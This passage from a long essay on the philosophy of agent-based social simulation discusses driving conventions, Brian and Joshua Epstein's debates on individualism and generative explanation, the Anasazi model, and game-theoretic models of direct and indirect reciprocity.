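| Road and traffic | Two lanes, 100 zones, 20 cars each way, fixed directions, moves in turn | Whether the cars converge on one side, which side, and for how long |
| Fixed dispositions | A random draw for each new driver | Which dispositions become common among survivors |
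| Habit | A starting value of zero, the updating rule, the habit weight | How strongly each driver leans to the left or right |
| Collisions | Death of both drivers, and random replacements | How many collisions happen, and when |

The model also assumes that drivers tend to follow other cars. The program sets any negative disposition to zero, so no driver ever prefers to go against the traffic. The model therefore explains how people who conform to the traffic just ahead of them can end up with one rule for the whole road, and why they often don't, but not why they conform. The drivers also have no way to resent or punish someone on the wrong side, so the result is a convention but not a norm.

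### How a convention changes the drivers

Suppose nearly all the cars keep left when a new driver joins the ring. The driver sees mostly left-hand traffic, goes left, and after 19 moves has a firm habit of keeping left. Later the driver comes to a stretch where most cars are on the right. A newcomer in the same surroundings might go right, but this driver probably won't, because the convention has already shaped the driver's habit.

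This is downward causation, the influence of an established social pattern on the individuals who produce it. Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish two forms. In the weaker form, the pattern changes the population without changing any individual in it. Drivers who don't fit the convention die more often, so their dispositions become rarer. In the stronger form, which they call "reconstitutive", the pattern changes the individuals. On the ring it does this only through habit, since the other four dispositions are fixed for life. Hodgson (2005), in *Instinct and Habit before Reason*, similarly distinguishes inherited instincts from learned habits in people.

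Downward causation can sound circular, because the drivers produce the convention and the convention then shapes the drivers. Bedau thinks the weakly emergent kind is no more mysterious than a traffic jam, which consists of cars and slows cars that arrive later. The convention on the ring at move 5,000 consists of where the cars are, and it affects habits from move 5,001 onwards. It doesn't compete with the individual cars as a cause, because it is nothing more than those cars and their positions.

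Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether calling a social pattern an emergent macrostate is compatible with explaining society through individuals. Hodgson and Knudsen think that starting from people with fixed preferences, as Menger did to explain money, is sometimes inadequate, since a convention may last partly because it has changed what people are inclined to do.

Gary Becker defended fixed preferences by supposing that people have underlying "meta-preferences" that never change but take past experience into account. On this view, a driver who has got used to driving on the left has the same meta-preferences as before but a different past. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that this would take an implausible amount of memory, because each driver would have to store at least 2,000 numbers after 500 moves. A driver with habits needs to store only two numbers, the current level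 of habituation and the number of moves so far.

The reply is a good reason to doubt that people keep complete records of their past, but it doesn't show that they lack a fixed rule. The program uses the same decision formula and updating rule throughout, and only the value of h changes. We can describe this equally accurately as a change in a driver's preferences or as a new input to a fixed rule. Either way, the modeller has to give the drivers something that their experience of other drivers can alter.

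The pattern can still be explained in terms of individuals. The word "convention" appears nowhere in the formula, and the program calculates every change in a driver's habits from which side that driver is on. The model does count against the idea that individuals must come to society fully formed, but not all individualists hold that idea. According to *What Is Methodological Individualism?* (Bulle, 2025), the tradition of Menger, Georg Simmel and Max Weber already included socially constructed meanings. *On the Connection Between Agent-Based Simulation and Methodological Individualism*, by Di Iorio and Chen, likewise rejects the argument that agent-based simulation cannot be individualist because it involves emergence.

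The philosopher Daniel Little long held that social things consist entirely of what individuals do and think, but in *Is ontological individualism still a viable social ontology* (2023) he writes that he is no longer fully confident of this, because people become the actors they are through contact with their communities. This causes no difficulty on the ring, where a driver's community is just the other drivers. Unlike any human community, though, the ring begins with 40 drivers who have no habits.

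### Brian Epstein's objection

Another philosopher, Brian Epstein (not the modeller Joshua Epstein), makes a different case against individualism. In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009), he argues that facts about individuals do not completely determine social facts. If he is right, a function of the households' states alone cannot capture everything social about the village.

His best-known example is from his book *The Ant Trap* (2015), and *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* (Guala, 2022) quotes it at length. Starbucks is already struggling financially when a power surge at night breaks the refrigerators in several of its shops. The milk spoils and the company's debts now exceed its assets, so it becomes insolvent while its owners, employees and accountants are asleep. The same could happen in the village if lightning burned down the shed holding the six rental ladders. The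 household that borrowed money to buy them would be bankrupt before anyone woke up.

A modeller can deal with this by adding the ladders to the list of states, so that the macrostate depends on objects as well as people. Many agent-based models already include objects, and Brian Epstein acknowledges in *Agent-Based Modeling and the Fallacies of Individualism* (2011) that the method is not strictly individualistic. He also accepts that some macrostates do not raise this problem, such as the density of traffic at an intersection, which depends only on the cars there.

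Brian Epstein also has a harder case, in which a social fact depends on things far away from the people it is about. A university's freshman class has four students, aged 17, 18, 19 and 20, so their average age is 18½. While all four are sitting in a lecture, the parents of the two youngest win the lottery and withdraw them. The average age of the class jumps to 19½, although nothing about the four people in the room has changed. A large company's debts may likewise depend on houses, contracts and other companies, and which of these matter can change during a simulation run. Epstein therefore suggests sometimes putting a social fact, such as a company's debts, into the model as an element with its own effects. He admits that this risks counting the same cause twice and gives up the aim of building everything from the bottom up.

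He does not deny that people make social rules. *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* separates what makes a social fact true from what sets up the conditions for its truth. A ladder in the village is overdue because three days have passed and it isn't back, and this is a fact about the ladder and the calendar. The limit is three days rather than four because of something the villagers did or accepted. A simulation might generate the limit from the villagers' behaviour and still need to represent the ladders to determine which are overdue.

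Guala offers the best reply to the Starbucks case. He argues that individualists need to show dependence on individuals alone only for the properties that social scientists use in general explanations and predictions, not for every social fact. Economic theory deals with costs, revenues and profits, not with refrigerators or the power surge that sets off a change in those quantities. The relevant property is the company's ability to create value, and standard economics treats value as depending on individuals. *Ontological Individualism Defended* (2026) also argues that dependence on physical things does not refute individualism.

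Guala admits that his defence depends on what social scientists end up needing. If they develop good general theories whose explanations rely partly on the physical properties of things, individualism will be hard to defend. His reply is also little help to someone modelling a particular village. If they want to know whether a household goes bankrupt, they have to keep track of its ladders.

The freshman case matters more than the Starbucks case for the attempt to derive institutions. A modeller can add ladders and refrigerators without assuming what the model is meant to explain, because they are not institutions. But whether somebody is a freshman depends on a university, its rules of enrolment and the authority of its trustees. A program meant to generate a household with the right to post rules has to contain whatever gives the household that right. If that is another institution, Brian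 Epstein's objection leads back to Hodgson's regress.

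## What a simulation must show to count as a derivation

Suppose a modeller has listed everything that went into the village program, and after fifty simulated years nearly every request for a tool succeeds. The best-known standard for judging whether the modeller has derived the practice of lending comes from Joshua Epstein, who summed it up in a motto in 1999: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To grow a pattern is to generate it from agents who deal with each other locally and without central direction. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) calls the motto the "methodological touchstone" for all agent-based modelling.

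### The motto in logical form

Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, also writes the motto in the notation of logic:

∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Here Gx means that somebody has generated the pattern x, and Ex that somebody has explained it. In words, if nobody has generated a pattern, nobody has explained it. It doesn't follow that whoever generates a pattern has explained it, and Epstein has rejected that inference since 1999. For him, a microspecification that is enough to produce a pattern has generative sufficiency, which makes it a candidate explanation. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) likewise treats generative sufficiency as a prerequisite for explaining how a pattern emerges.

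In 1999, Epstein limited the motto to problems about how patterns form. The 2005 version ends with "you didn't explain it", which seems to cover every kind of social explanation.

Generating a pattern is easy if the agents can be anything. A modeller who wants 27 of the 31 households to be lending in year fifty can write a script that tells each household what to do every day. Epstein excludes such programs by restricting the agents. In 2005 he asked for "cognitively plausible" agents who reach the pattern within a reasonable time. By plausible he mainly meant that agents have limited information and limited ability to calculate. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* he asks for more, because he thinks emotion and social influence also drive much of what people do. The standard is demanding mainly because of these restrictions, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as plausible.

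### Equilibria that nobody reaches

Economists often explain a pattern by showing that it is a Nash equilibrium. Epstein's main complaint is that people may have no way of reaching that equilibrium.

In the narrow lane, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. Suppose 31 drivers use the lane. Each tosses a coin every morning to choose a side, and they stop tossing only when all 31 coins agree. The chance of this on any one morning is 2 in 2³¹, or about one in a billion, so they would wait 2.9 million years on average. With ten drivers, the average wait would be 512 days.

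Both groups have the same equilibria, and it is easy to prove that both will eventually reach one. Neither fact explains how a real village of 31 drivers came to drive on the left. If the drivers drive on whichever side they have seen others use most, they can agree far sooner, so the explanation has to include the rule the drivers follow.

Epstein gives examples from published models. In a model of economic classes that he built with Robert Axtell and Peyton Young, the time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents and their memory length, and becomes astronomical with more than 100 agents whose memory length exceeds 10. In a simple game that he published with Ross Hammond in 2002, almost all the equilibria are unreachable, however long the agents play.

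People don't always reason their way to an equilibrium either. *Inverse Generative Social Science* recalls an early experiment at the RAND Corporation in which two researchers played 100 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing the number in advance. In the last game, neither player has anything to lose by refusing to cooperate. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the 99th game, and so on back to the first. The only equilibrium outcome is refusal in every game, but one player cooperated in 68 games and the other in 78.

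Epstein compares this to Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that mathematics contains true statements that its own rules cannot prove. In the analogy, an equilibrium corresponds to a true statement, and a reachable equilibrium to a provable one. The argument doesn't need the analogy, since the example of the coin-tossing drivers shows the same thing with simple arithmetic.

### What a single run proves

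Epstein, like Axtell and Farmer, treats every run of a model as a theorem, a strict deduction that someone with enough patience could do by hand.

Random events don't change this, because computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed formula. One common method multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m:

xₙ₊₁ = (a·xₙ + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the sequence begins 7, 6, 1, 8, 11. Real programs use much larger numbers so the sequence takes a very long time to repeat.

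What does the modeller deduce? Epstein imagines a country with three people, A, B and C, and six units of wealth that nobody can split. One person has 3 units, another has 2 and the third has 1, and the modeller wants to explain this 3:2:1 distribution. It doesn't matter who has what, so a run succeeds if it ends in any of these six arrangements:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
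| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The target is the statement that one of these six arrangements holds, and a run that ends in any of them proves the statement true of the run's final state. Epstein thinks many social patterns have this form. For example, the statement that a street is segregated is a long list of possible arrangements of households, joined by "or".

A simulation that generates the target may still prove little. Suppose a program hands out the six units one at a time, each to a person picked at random. Of the 3⁶, or 729, equally likely sequences, 360 produce a 3:2:1 split, so a program with no work, trade or inheritance generates the target in nearly half its runs.

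A second program favours the rich by making each person's chance of getting the next unit proportional to one plus the number of units they already have. Everyone is equally likely to get the first unit, but whoever gets it has a one in two chance of getting the second, while each of the others has a one in four chance. Under this program, all 28 ways of sharing the six units are equally likely, and 6 of them are successes.

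| Result | Units go to people at random | Richer people are favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 3:2:1, in any order | 49 per cent of runs | 21 per cent of runs |
| One person gets all six | 0.4 per cent | 11 per cent |

A single successful run proves that one of these rules, with one seed, leads to 3:2:1. Another seed may lead to 2:2:2. We also can't use one run to tell the two programs apart, since both can produce 3:2:1. The difference shows only over many runs, and most clearly in results other than the target, such as how often one person ends up with everything.

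A claim about what a rule usually does therefore needs many runs, and a claim about what it always does needs a proof. The figures in the table amount to a proof because, with six units, every case can be worked through. Axtell (2000), in *Why Agents?*, notes that when equations describe a process completely and can be solved exactly, an agent model merely presents the results. Most models of norms or markets are too complicated to solve exactly, so modellers rely on samples. A pattern that appears in all of 100 runs may still fail for some seeds. A rule that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure.

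Epstein accepts this limit. He describes the study of many runs as "induction over a sample distribution of theorems", meaning that the result of each run is certain but a generalisation from many runs is not.

One run is sometimes enough to refute a claim. A single run in which lending spreads without a law refutes the claim that it never can, at least for agents like those in the model. A single run in which lending doesn't spread also refutes the claim that it always does.

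### The Anasazi walking backwards

Epstein warns that a simulation can generate the right pattern without explaining it. His best-known example uses the simulation he and his colleagues built of the Anasazi (Ancestral Puebloans), who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until about 1300. If the simulated households reached the right places by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, he writes, nobody would accept this as an explanation of how real people settled the valley.

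He also mentions a mathematical formula that draws a convincing picture of a fern. It draws the parts in an order in which no fern grows, starting with the tip, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then the tip again.

The actual Anasazi model is more sensible. The team reconstructed the valley's water, soil and drought for each hectare and year from 800 to 1300. They placed artificial households where real ones had stood in 800 and gave them simple rules for choosing homes and fields. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300. But it was generally too large, and some households stayed on after the real ones had all gone. Epstein took this failure as evidence too. If the valley could still feed some people, food alone may not explain why everybody left, and institutions or other cultural factors probably played a part.

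A later version, whose households varied more, fitted the record better. But Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and found that its fit depended on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households its harvests could feed. The agents' behaviour improved the fit only modestly over a much simpler estimate, in which the population equals the carrying capacity.

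Janssen in effect removed the households' decisions from the model and found that most of the pattern remained. The model does generate the population curve, and its households don't behave absurdly. But the curve is weak evidence about how households made decisions, because it comes mostly from the harvests.

### Searching for other ways to generate a pattern

If two sets of rules generate the same pattern equally well, Epstein recommends testing the rules themselves, for example in psychology experiments. His simulation with Axtell of when Americans retire shows why such tests matter. It fit best when 10 per cent of agents calculated the ideal age, 5 per cent retired at random and 85 per cent copied the people they knew. This fit doesn't show that 85 per cent of Americans copy, because some other mixture of rules that nobody has tried might fit just as well.

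Inverse generative social science is a way of looking for such alternatives. Normally a modeller designs the agents and sees what pattern they produce. Here the modeller starts with the pattern and has a computer search for agents that produce it. Epstein lists six things the modeller must choose, and a study by Gunaratne and colleagues, which *Inverse Generative Social Science* describes, provides an example:

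1. The target, which in this study is a stable, racially mixed pattern of housing.
2. The building blocks for the agents' rules, such as the share of neighbours of the household's own colour, the average age of a neighbourhood, the distance to a new home, and how often the household has moved before.
3. The permitted ways of combining them, such as multiplying or dividing one by another.
4. A measure of how close a result is to the target.
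5. A search method. An evolutionary algorithm scores a collection of rules, discards the worst, and makes new rules by altering the survivors or swapping parts between them.
6. A point at which to stop, here after a fixed number of rounds.

The study extends a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which households move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Schelling's households end up segregated even if each is content with one similar neighbour in four. Gunaratne and colleagues wanted rules that produce mixed neighbourhoods instead. On their measure of mixing, which has a maximum of 0.333, Schelling's rule scored 0.061 and the best rule the computer found scored 0.305. Under that rule, a household values a location at minus its tendency to move, divided by the share of similar neighbours there. Epstein writes that he doesn't find this intuitive. That is a point in favour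 of searching by computer, since a human designer would probably never have tried the rule.

The best rule was also much simpler than the runner-up, but this was partly luck. In an earlier search for rules that reproduce drinking habits in New York State, the best-fitting rule was the most complicated of the top eight. It had square roots nested three deep, which makes it an implausible account of how people decide whether to have another drink.

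The search can't remove the modeller's assumptions, because it uses only the building blocks on the list. In the drinking study, one of these is the agent's sense of how much others disapprove of drinking. A search that starts with disapproval may show how a norm affects drinking, but it cannot derive the norm. To study where norms come from, a modeller would have to give the search only building blocks like memory, payoffs and copying, and see whether disapproval emerges.

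*Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* (2024) argues that the method doesn't strictly need an agent model, since an algorithm can extract rules directly from a survey or an experiment. Such rules may describe individuals well, but nobody knows what pattern they would produce until somebody simulates a population of agents who follow them. Without that simulation, the rules don't explain the pattern by Epstein's standard.

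### Does every social explanation need a simulation?

Daniel Little thinks Epstein claims too much. In *Generativism* (2017), he points out that much of social life is neither local nor decentralised. An armoured division advances under a chain of command, a union's officers prepare a strike, and somebody coordinates the singers in a choir. Little says agent-based models seem unable to represent this kind of coordination.

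This last claim goes too far. A modeller can write in a commander who sends orders to every soldier, and Epstein's 2023 text explicitly allows modellers to posit a central bank. The modeller would then be assuming the commander's authority, but could still derive the effects of the orders. The agents needn't be individual people either. Marchionni and Ylikoski argue in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation* that generative explanation has no necessary connection with the principle that individuals explain society.

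However, the motto fails as a rule for all social explanation, as Little argues. The Swedish parliament's decision explains why the country switched to driving on the right, without any simulation. Even under the 1999 motto, which covers only the emergence of patterns, the Swedish switch seems to remain unexplained until somebody has grown it. It makes more sense to apply the motto only to patterns that nobody planned. Anybody who claims that norms or markets arose unplanned from favours between individuals should therefore have to show how that could happen.

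Little also objects that models are too abstract to generate anything real. A model of civil unrest may contain only discontent and fear, while real unrest also depends on many other factors, such as organisations, places and rumours. Adding them may change the overall result, so the model generates only a simplified pattern that resembles unrest.

That seems correct, and it means that a modeller who wants to explain a real event has to show both that the rules generate the pattern in the model and that the model resembles the real case in the ways that matter. Running the model can establish only the first. Little thinks the approach gives valuable insights into decentralised processes, but he objects to treating it as the basis for everything else.

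### Explanation or only a possibility?

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff goes further and doubts that simulations like the Anasazi model explain even the events they were built for. *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* contrasts them with simulated car crashes. Crash engineers use well-confirmed laws of motion and measure the properties of each part of the car, so their simulation can explain why a windscreen broke. The Anasazi model has no comparable laws, only rules about when households move, and Grüne-Yanoff asks what evidence supports those rules.

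The model's fit with the historical record is poor evidence for its rules, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. Nobody can observe the Anasazi, and other small farming societies differ widely in how much their members help and share. Experiments would also be hard to apply. The model uses the same rules when a few settlers arrive in an empty valley, when the valley is crowded, when it declines and when people flee, so experimenters would need to test them in all these conditions. If they could do that, Grüne-Yanoff says, they would learn everything interesting from the experiments and wouldn't need the simulation.

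Epstein can reply that he only ever called such models candidates, and he considers having many generators an embarrassment of riches. Grüne-Yanoff sees this as a problem, because a candidate is worth little when there are thousands of others. Narrowing the possibilities down to two or three would be progress, but a model that works with almost any parameters hardly narrows them.

He does see another use for such models. Some climate researchers built a simulation from well-accepted physical laws, but its stable winds became chaotic after about four simulated weeks. They fixed this by assuming, falsely, that the atmosphere never loses kinetic energy. The new model showed that something must keep the real atmosphere stable, but not what. Similarly, a village model might show that lending collapses unless something deters people who never lend. The deterrent could be gossip, exclusion or fear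 of an angry spirit, and the model wouldn't show which.

Other writers value possible explanations more highly. Priori (2025), in *Simulare per spiegare*, argues that agent-based models do explain, because they show how something could have happened. Davis, in *Agent-Based Modeling's Open Methodology Approach*, connects the models with abduction, or reasoning from an observation to the theory that seems most likely to explain it. Researchers expect such reasoning to be incomplete and open to challenge.

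Grüne-Yanoff's argument is strong against the claim that a simulation has explained why the Anasazi left, though his standard would also rule out much of what historians and social scientists call explanation. It has less force against claims that something is possible. Hodgson doubts that anyone can explain institutions without assuming others, and a model that did so would be a counterexample even if it matched no real history. But to show that the norms people actually have arose this way, a modeller would still need the evidence that Grüne-Yanoff asks for.

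Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, turn this difference into a scale. A model at level 0 is a sandbox with no particular pattern to explain. At level 1 the modeller defines a pattern and may reproduce it by any means. At level 2 the modeller also proposes which parts of the program stand for which real causes, and at level 3 adds evidence that they do. To show why level 1 isn't enough, they borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers correctly even though most people don't multiply that way.

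### A checklist

Anyone who claims to have derived a norm, an institution or a market from simpler beginnings should be able to meet seven requirements.

1. **List the posits.** The list should include the assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as the rule for copying, the order in which agents act, and the fact that borrowed ladders always come back.

2. **Keep the target out of the posits.** No rule should tell agents to produce the pattern or reward them for producing it. Some cases are less obvious. Grüne-Yanoff considers adding a rule to the Anasazi model under which people who leave pull a rapidly growing number of others after them. The valley would then empty, but the rule is so close to the exodus itself that it would hardly explain it. It is a good sign if the pattern sometimes fails to appear, as it did on Hodgson and Knudsen's ring when drivers had no habits.

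3. **Run removal tests.** The modeller takes out one element, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, compared matched runs with and without a single rule, using agents that run on language models. Of the 23 rules they tested, 12 clearly changed the outcome in the predicted direction. But a rule can work for the wrong reason. In one of their simulations, cooperation was supposed to spread as agents saw others cooperate, yet some rules changed contributions in the first round, before anybody had seen anything. Removal can also mislead when two elements do the same job. If memory and gossip can each sustain lending, taking out either one will seem to make no difference, so the modeller should also take out both.

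4. **Report the spread over seeds and parameters.** How many runs are enough depends on the question. Liu and colleagues could identify the most influential of five rules from as few as eight combinations of language model and wording. When they drew samples of 40 combinations, their conclusions about whether each rule had an effect matched those from the full set only 80 per cent of the time. Changing the rules themselves is harder to do systematically, because nobody has a useful measure of how far apart two rules are. Epstein asks whether "Call home" is closer to "Eat a pie" than to "Vote for Jones". A modeller can still try several reasonable versions of each rule.

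5. **Check the time scale.** If households copy each other once a year and lending takes 2,000 rounds of copying to spread, the model predicts a wait of 2,000 years. The modeller should say how much real time a step represents and whether the pattern could have formed in the time available.

6. **Find independent evidence for the agents' rules.** A good fit with the target doesn't count here, since the modeller may have chosen the rules to get it. Experiments and fieldwork can help, and so can predictions about data that the modeller hasn't used. Epstein gives prediction only a minor role in judging explanations, which *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* calls contrary to centuries of scientific practice. A model can do without this evidence if the claim is only that a norm could arise among agents of a certain kind. It needs the evidence if the claim is that real norms arose this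 way.

7. **Have somebody else rebuild the model.** A run is a deduction from the program as written, which may differ from the program the modeller meant to write. Somebody who writes it again from the published description may find errors, or assumptions that the description left out. They may also learn which parts of the model matter, as Janssen did with the Anasazi and as others did with Robert Axelrod's well-known model of norms.

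## Reciprocity: how it works and how far it reaches

A household in the one-off donation game always does better by refusing to lend. But if it will probably meet the same neighbour again, it may be refused loans later if it refuses one today. Direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you, depends on repeated meetings. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others, and it depends on information spreading about who has helped.

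### Returning favours

Suppose two households play the game, and after each round there is a chance w that they will play another. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten when w = 0.9.

A household that plays tit-for-tat lends in the first round and afterwards does whatever its neighbour did in the round before. Two such households lend every time, and each earns b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A household that always refuses gets one loan from a tit-for-tat neighbour, worth b, and nothing after that. So tit-for-tat resists constant refusal if

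(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to

w > c/b

Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation if w, the probability of another round, is greater than c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If a loan costs the lender 1 and is worth 3 to the borrower, w must be above 1/3, which means an average of just over one and a half rounds. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists this as one of five conditions under which cooperation can evolve. The same threshold applies to a player who refuses only every second time. When w is above c/b, that player earns less against tit-for-tat than another tit-for-tat player would.

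The condition shows that reciprocity can last once it is common, but not that it can spread. In a village where most households refuse, a tit-for-tat household loses 1 to nearly everyone it deals with. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat does better than constant refusal only if its share of the village is above (1 − w)/(2w). This threshold is half the village at w = 0.5 and about 6 per cent at w = 0.9. Below it, households that copy the more successful strategy will go back to refusing.

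A few reciprocators can overcome this if enough of their partners are also reciprocators. At w = 0.9, they come out ahead even if only one partner in 20 is. Relatives who live close together might meet that often. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, accept that this could explain how reciprocity between pairs began, but point out that such reciprocity should then be common in other animals that live in groups, and it is very rare.

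Reciprocity can also decay after it has spread. In a village where everyone plays tit-for-tat, a household that lends to anybody earns the same as the rest, so such households can become common by chance. Once they are, a household that always refuses can exploit them. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) shows this happening in a simulated population of 20.

They also warn against limiting agents to tit-for-tat, always lending and always refusing. Two of these three strategies are cooperative, so the list favours cooperation from the start. When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, the agents still cooperated, but less. The list of possible strategies is therefore one of the model's assumptions.

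*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has agents learn from their own rewards instead of copying each other. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight they give the next round compared with this one. These agents do not settle on tit-for-tat. If your neighbour plays tit-for-tat and has just refused you, retaliating starts a series of alternating refusals. When γ is above c/b, lending straight away brings more reward, so an agent learning against tit-for-tat ends up always lending.

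The learners did reliably arrive at a different strategy, win-stay, lose-shift. A household that follows it lends if both households did the same thing last time and refuses if they did different things. If one household refuses by mistake, both refuse in the next round and then both lend again. A deliberate refusal gains 1 now and loses 2 next round, so cooperation is stable if γ is above c/(b − c), which is 1/2 here. This condition is stricter than the one for tit-for-tat, but the strategy recovers from mistakes.

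### Helping those who help others

In a large village, two households may rarely deal with each other more than once. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed that natural selection can still favour helping if people direct their help towards those who have helped others.

Let q be the chance that a household knows its partner's reputation. Suppose everyone lends except to those they know to be refusers, and each household is the lender as often as the borrower. A household that follows this practice earns b − c for each pair of encounters. A refuser gets a loan only from someone who hasn't heard about it, and so earns (1 − q)b. Lending pays better if b − c > (1 − q)b, or

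q > c/b

This condition has the same form as the one on w. For the ladder, villagers need to know the reputations of more than a third of the people they deal with. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, points out that many models of indirect reciprocity implicitly assume groups that are large compared with the expected number of interactions. In a smaller group, households could also rely on their own past dealings with each other.

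For learning agents, Geng and colleagues derive the condition γq > c/b, because the harm from a bad reputation comes later. When c/b is one third, q must be above 0.37 if γ is 0.9, and above two thirds if γ is 0.5. But in their simulation of this case, the modellers fixed the agents to always refuse partners with a bad reputation, so the agents learned only whether to help partners with a good one.

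### Rules for judging

Villagers also need a rule for deciding who has a good reputation. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, a household gets a good reputation by lending and a bad one by refusing.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists found image scoring does not keep cooperation stable when people make mistakes. Suppose a household means to lend its ladder but can't because the ladder has just broken, and so gets a bad reputation. The next neighbour it asks for a loan refuses because of that reputation, as it should, and gets a bad reputation too. Anyone who then refuses that neighbour also gets one.

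Better rules also consider whom the household helped or refused. The table compares image scoring with two of them.

| What the household did | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good neighbour | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good neighbour | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad neighbour | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad neighbour | Bad | Good | Good |

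The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for good rules systematically. They let a judgement depend on three things: what the household did, its own reputation and its neighbour's reputation. That makes eight situations, and a rule can judge each one good or bad, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. There are also 16 ways of deciding whom to help, which makes 4,096 combinations.

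Eight of these, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and stable despite errors. They agree on five of the eight judgements. Helping a good neighbour is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the household's own reputation. A good household may also refuse a bad neighbour without losing its good reputation. The other three judgements can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. The eight include Simple Standing and Stern Judging but not image scoring.

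*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to groups of three who contribute to a common project. The 128 most robust rules follow a principle that the paper sums up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A good member contributes if both others are good and stops if exactly one is bad. These rules remain stable when contributions are multiplied by only 1.1 before the group shares them out, and every other cooperative rule in the study fails at that level. Under 12 of the 128, though, nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation if too many people start with one.

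People seem to judge roughly this way. In an experiment reported in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025), whether participants accepted a justified refusal depended on the reputation of the person who refused.

### When villagers disagree

The leading eight were designed for a population whose members all agree on everyone's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) compares this to a central authority that watches everybody and assigns the reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) also assumes agreement, and calls this assumption "a strong idealization".

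Suppose instead that two villagers, Ann and Ben, watch every loan and apply Stern Judging, but each keeps their own opinions. Ann thinks Carl is good and Ben thinks he is bad. If Dora lends to Carl, Ann approves of her for helping a good man, and Ben disapproves of her for helping a bad one. If Dora refuses, Ann disapproves and Ben approves. Either way, their disagreement about Carl leads them to disagree about Dora too.

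Let d be the share of villagers they disagree about, and e the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake in a judgement. After everyone has had one more request for a loan, the expected share is

d′ = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

The disagreement d stops changing only when it reaches 1/2, however small the error rate e is, unless e is zero. If Ann and Ben each make a mistake in 1 per cent of judgements, they will on average disagree about 17 per cent of the village after ten rounds and 43 per cent after fifty. Eventually they agree no more often than two coin tosses would, and a villager with a good reputation with Ann is no more likely than anyone else to have one with Ben.

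Other rules spread disagreement less. Under Simple Standing, Ann and Ben would both approve if Dora lent to Carl, and would disagree only if she refused. Under image scoring, they would agree in both cases because Carl's reputation wouldn't matter. Ignoring his reputation has a drawback, though, because the better rules use it to avoid punishing justified refusals. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) notes that Stern Judging and another strict member of the leading eight fail to sustain cooperation once people disagree.

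Gossip can help Ann and Ben settle their disagreement about Carl. The model in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) varies the amount of gossip. Without gossip, opinions are private and disagreement is highest. As gossip increases, people agree more, and with unlimited gossip every reputation is public.

### Is the judging rule already a norm?

Agents in these models usually judge one another by the same rule, even when they hold private opinions. For example, in *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025), each agent has its own opinion of every other agent, but the model assumes that "everyone shares a common norm".

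The judging rule can fairly be called a norm because it is shared, it is one of hundreds of possible rules, and it specifies whom to treat badly and for what. A modeller who writes the rule into the program has supplied the content of the norm. The program can then show whether people will follow a norm of lending to those judged good when others judge them by it. This is informative, since under many rules they won't, but it does not show where the norm came from.

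The agents also need to agree on what a reputation means. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents received each other's reputations as a 1 or a 0. They cooperated far less when the experimenters did not tell them which number meant a good reputation.

Some modellers have tried to generate the judging rule by letting rules compete. In *Stern-Judging* (2006), whole tribes compete, each with its own rule, and Stern Judging takes over. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) lets people move between groups that judge differently. Stern Judging tends to win there even if it starts in the minority, and both it and Simple Standing always beat image scoring. The competition in these models explains which rule a society ends up with, but not how a group comes to share one, because the members of each group agree on a rule from the beginning.

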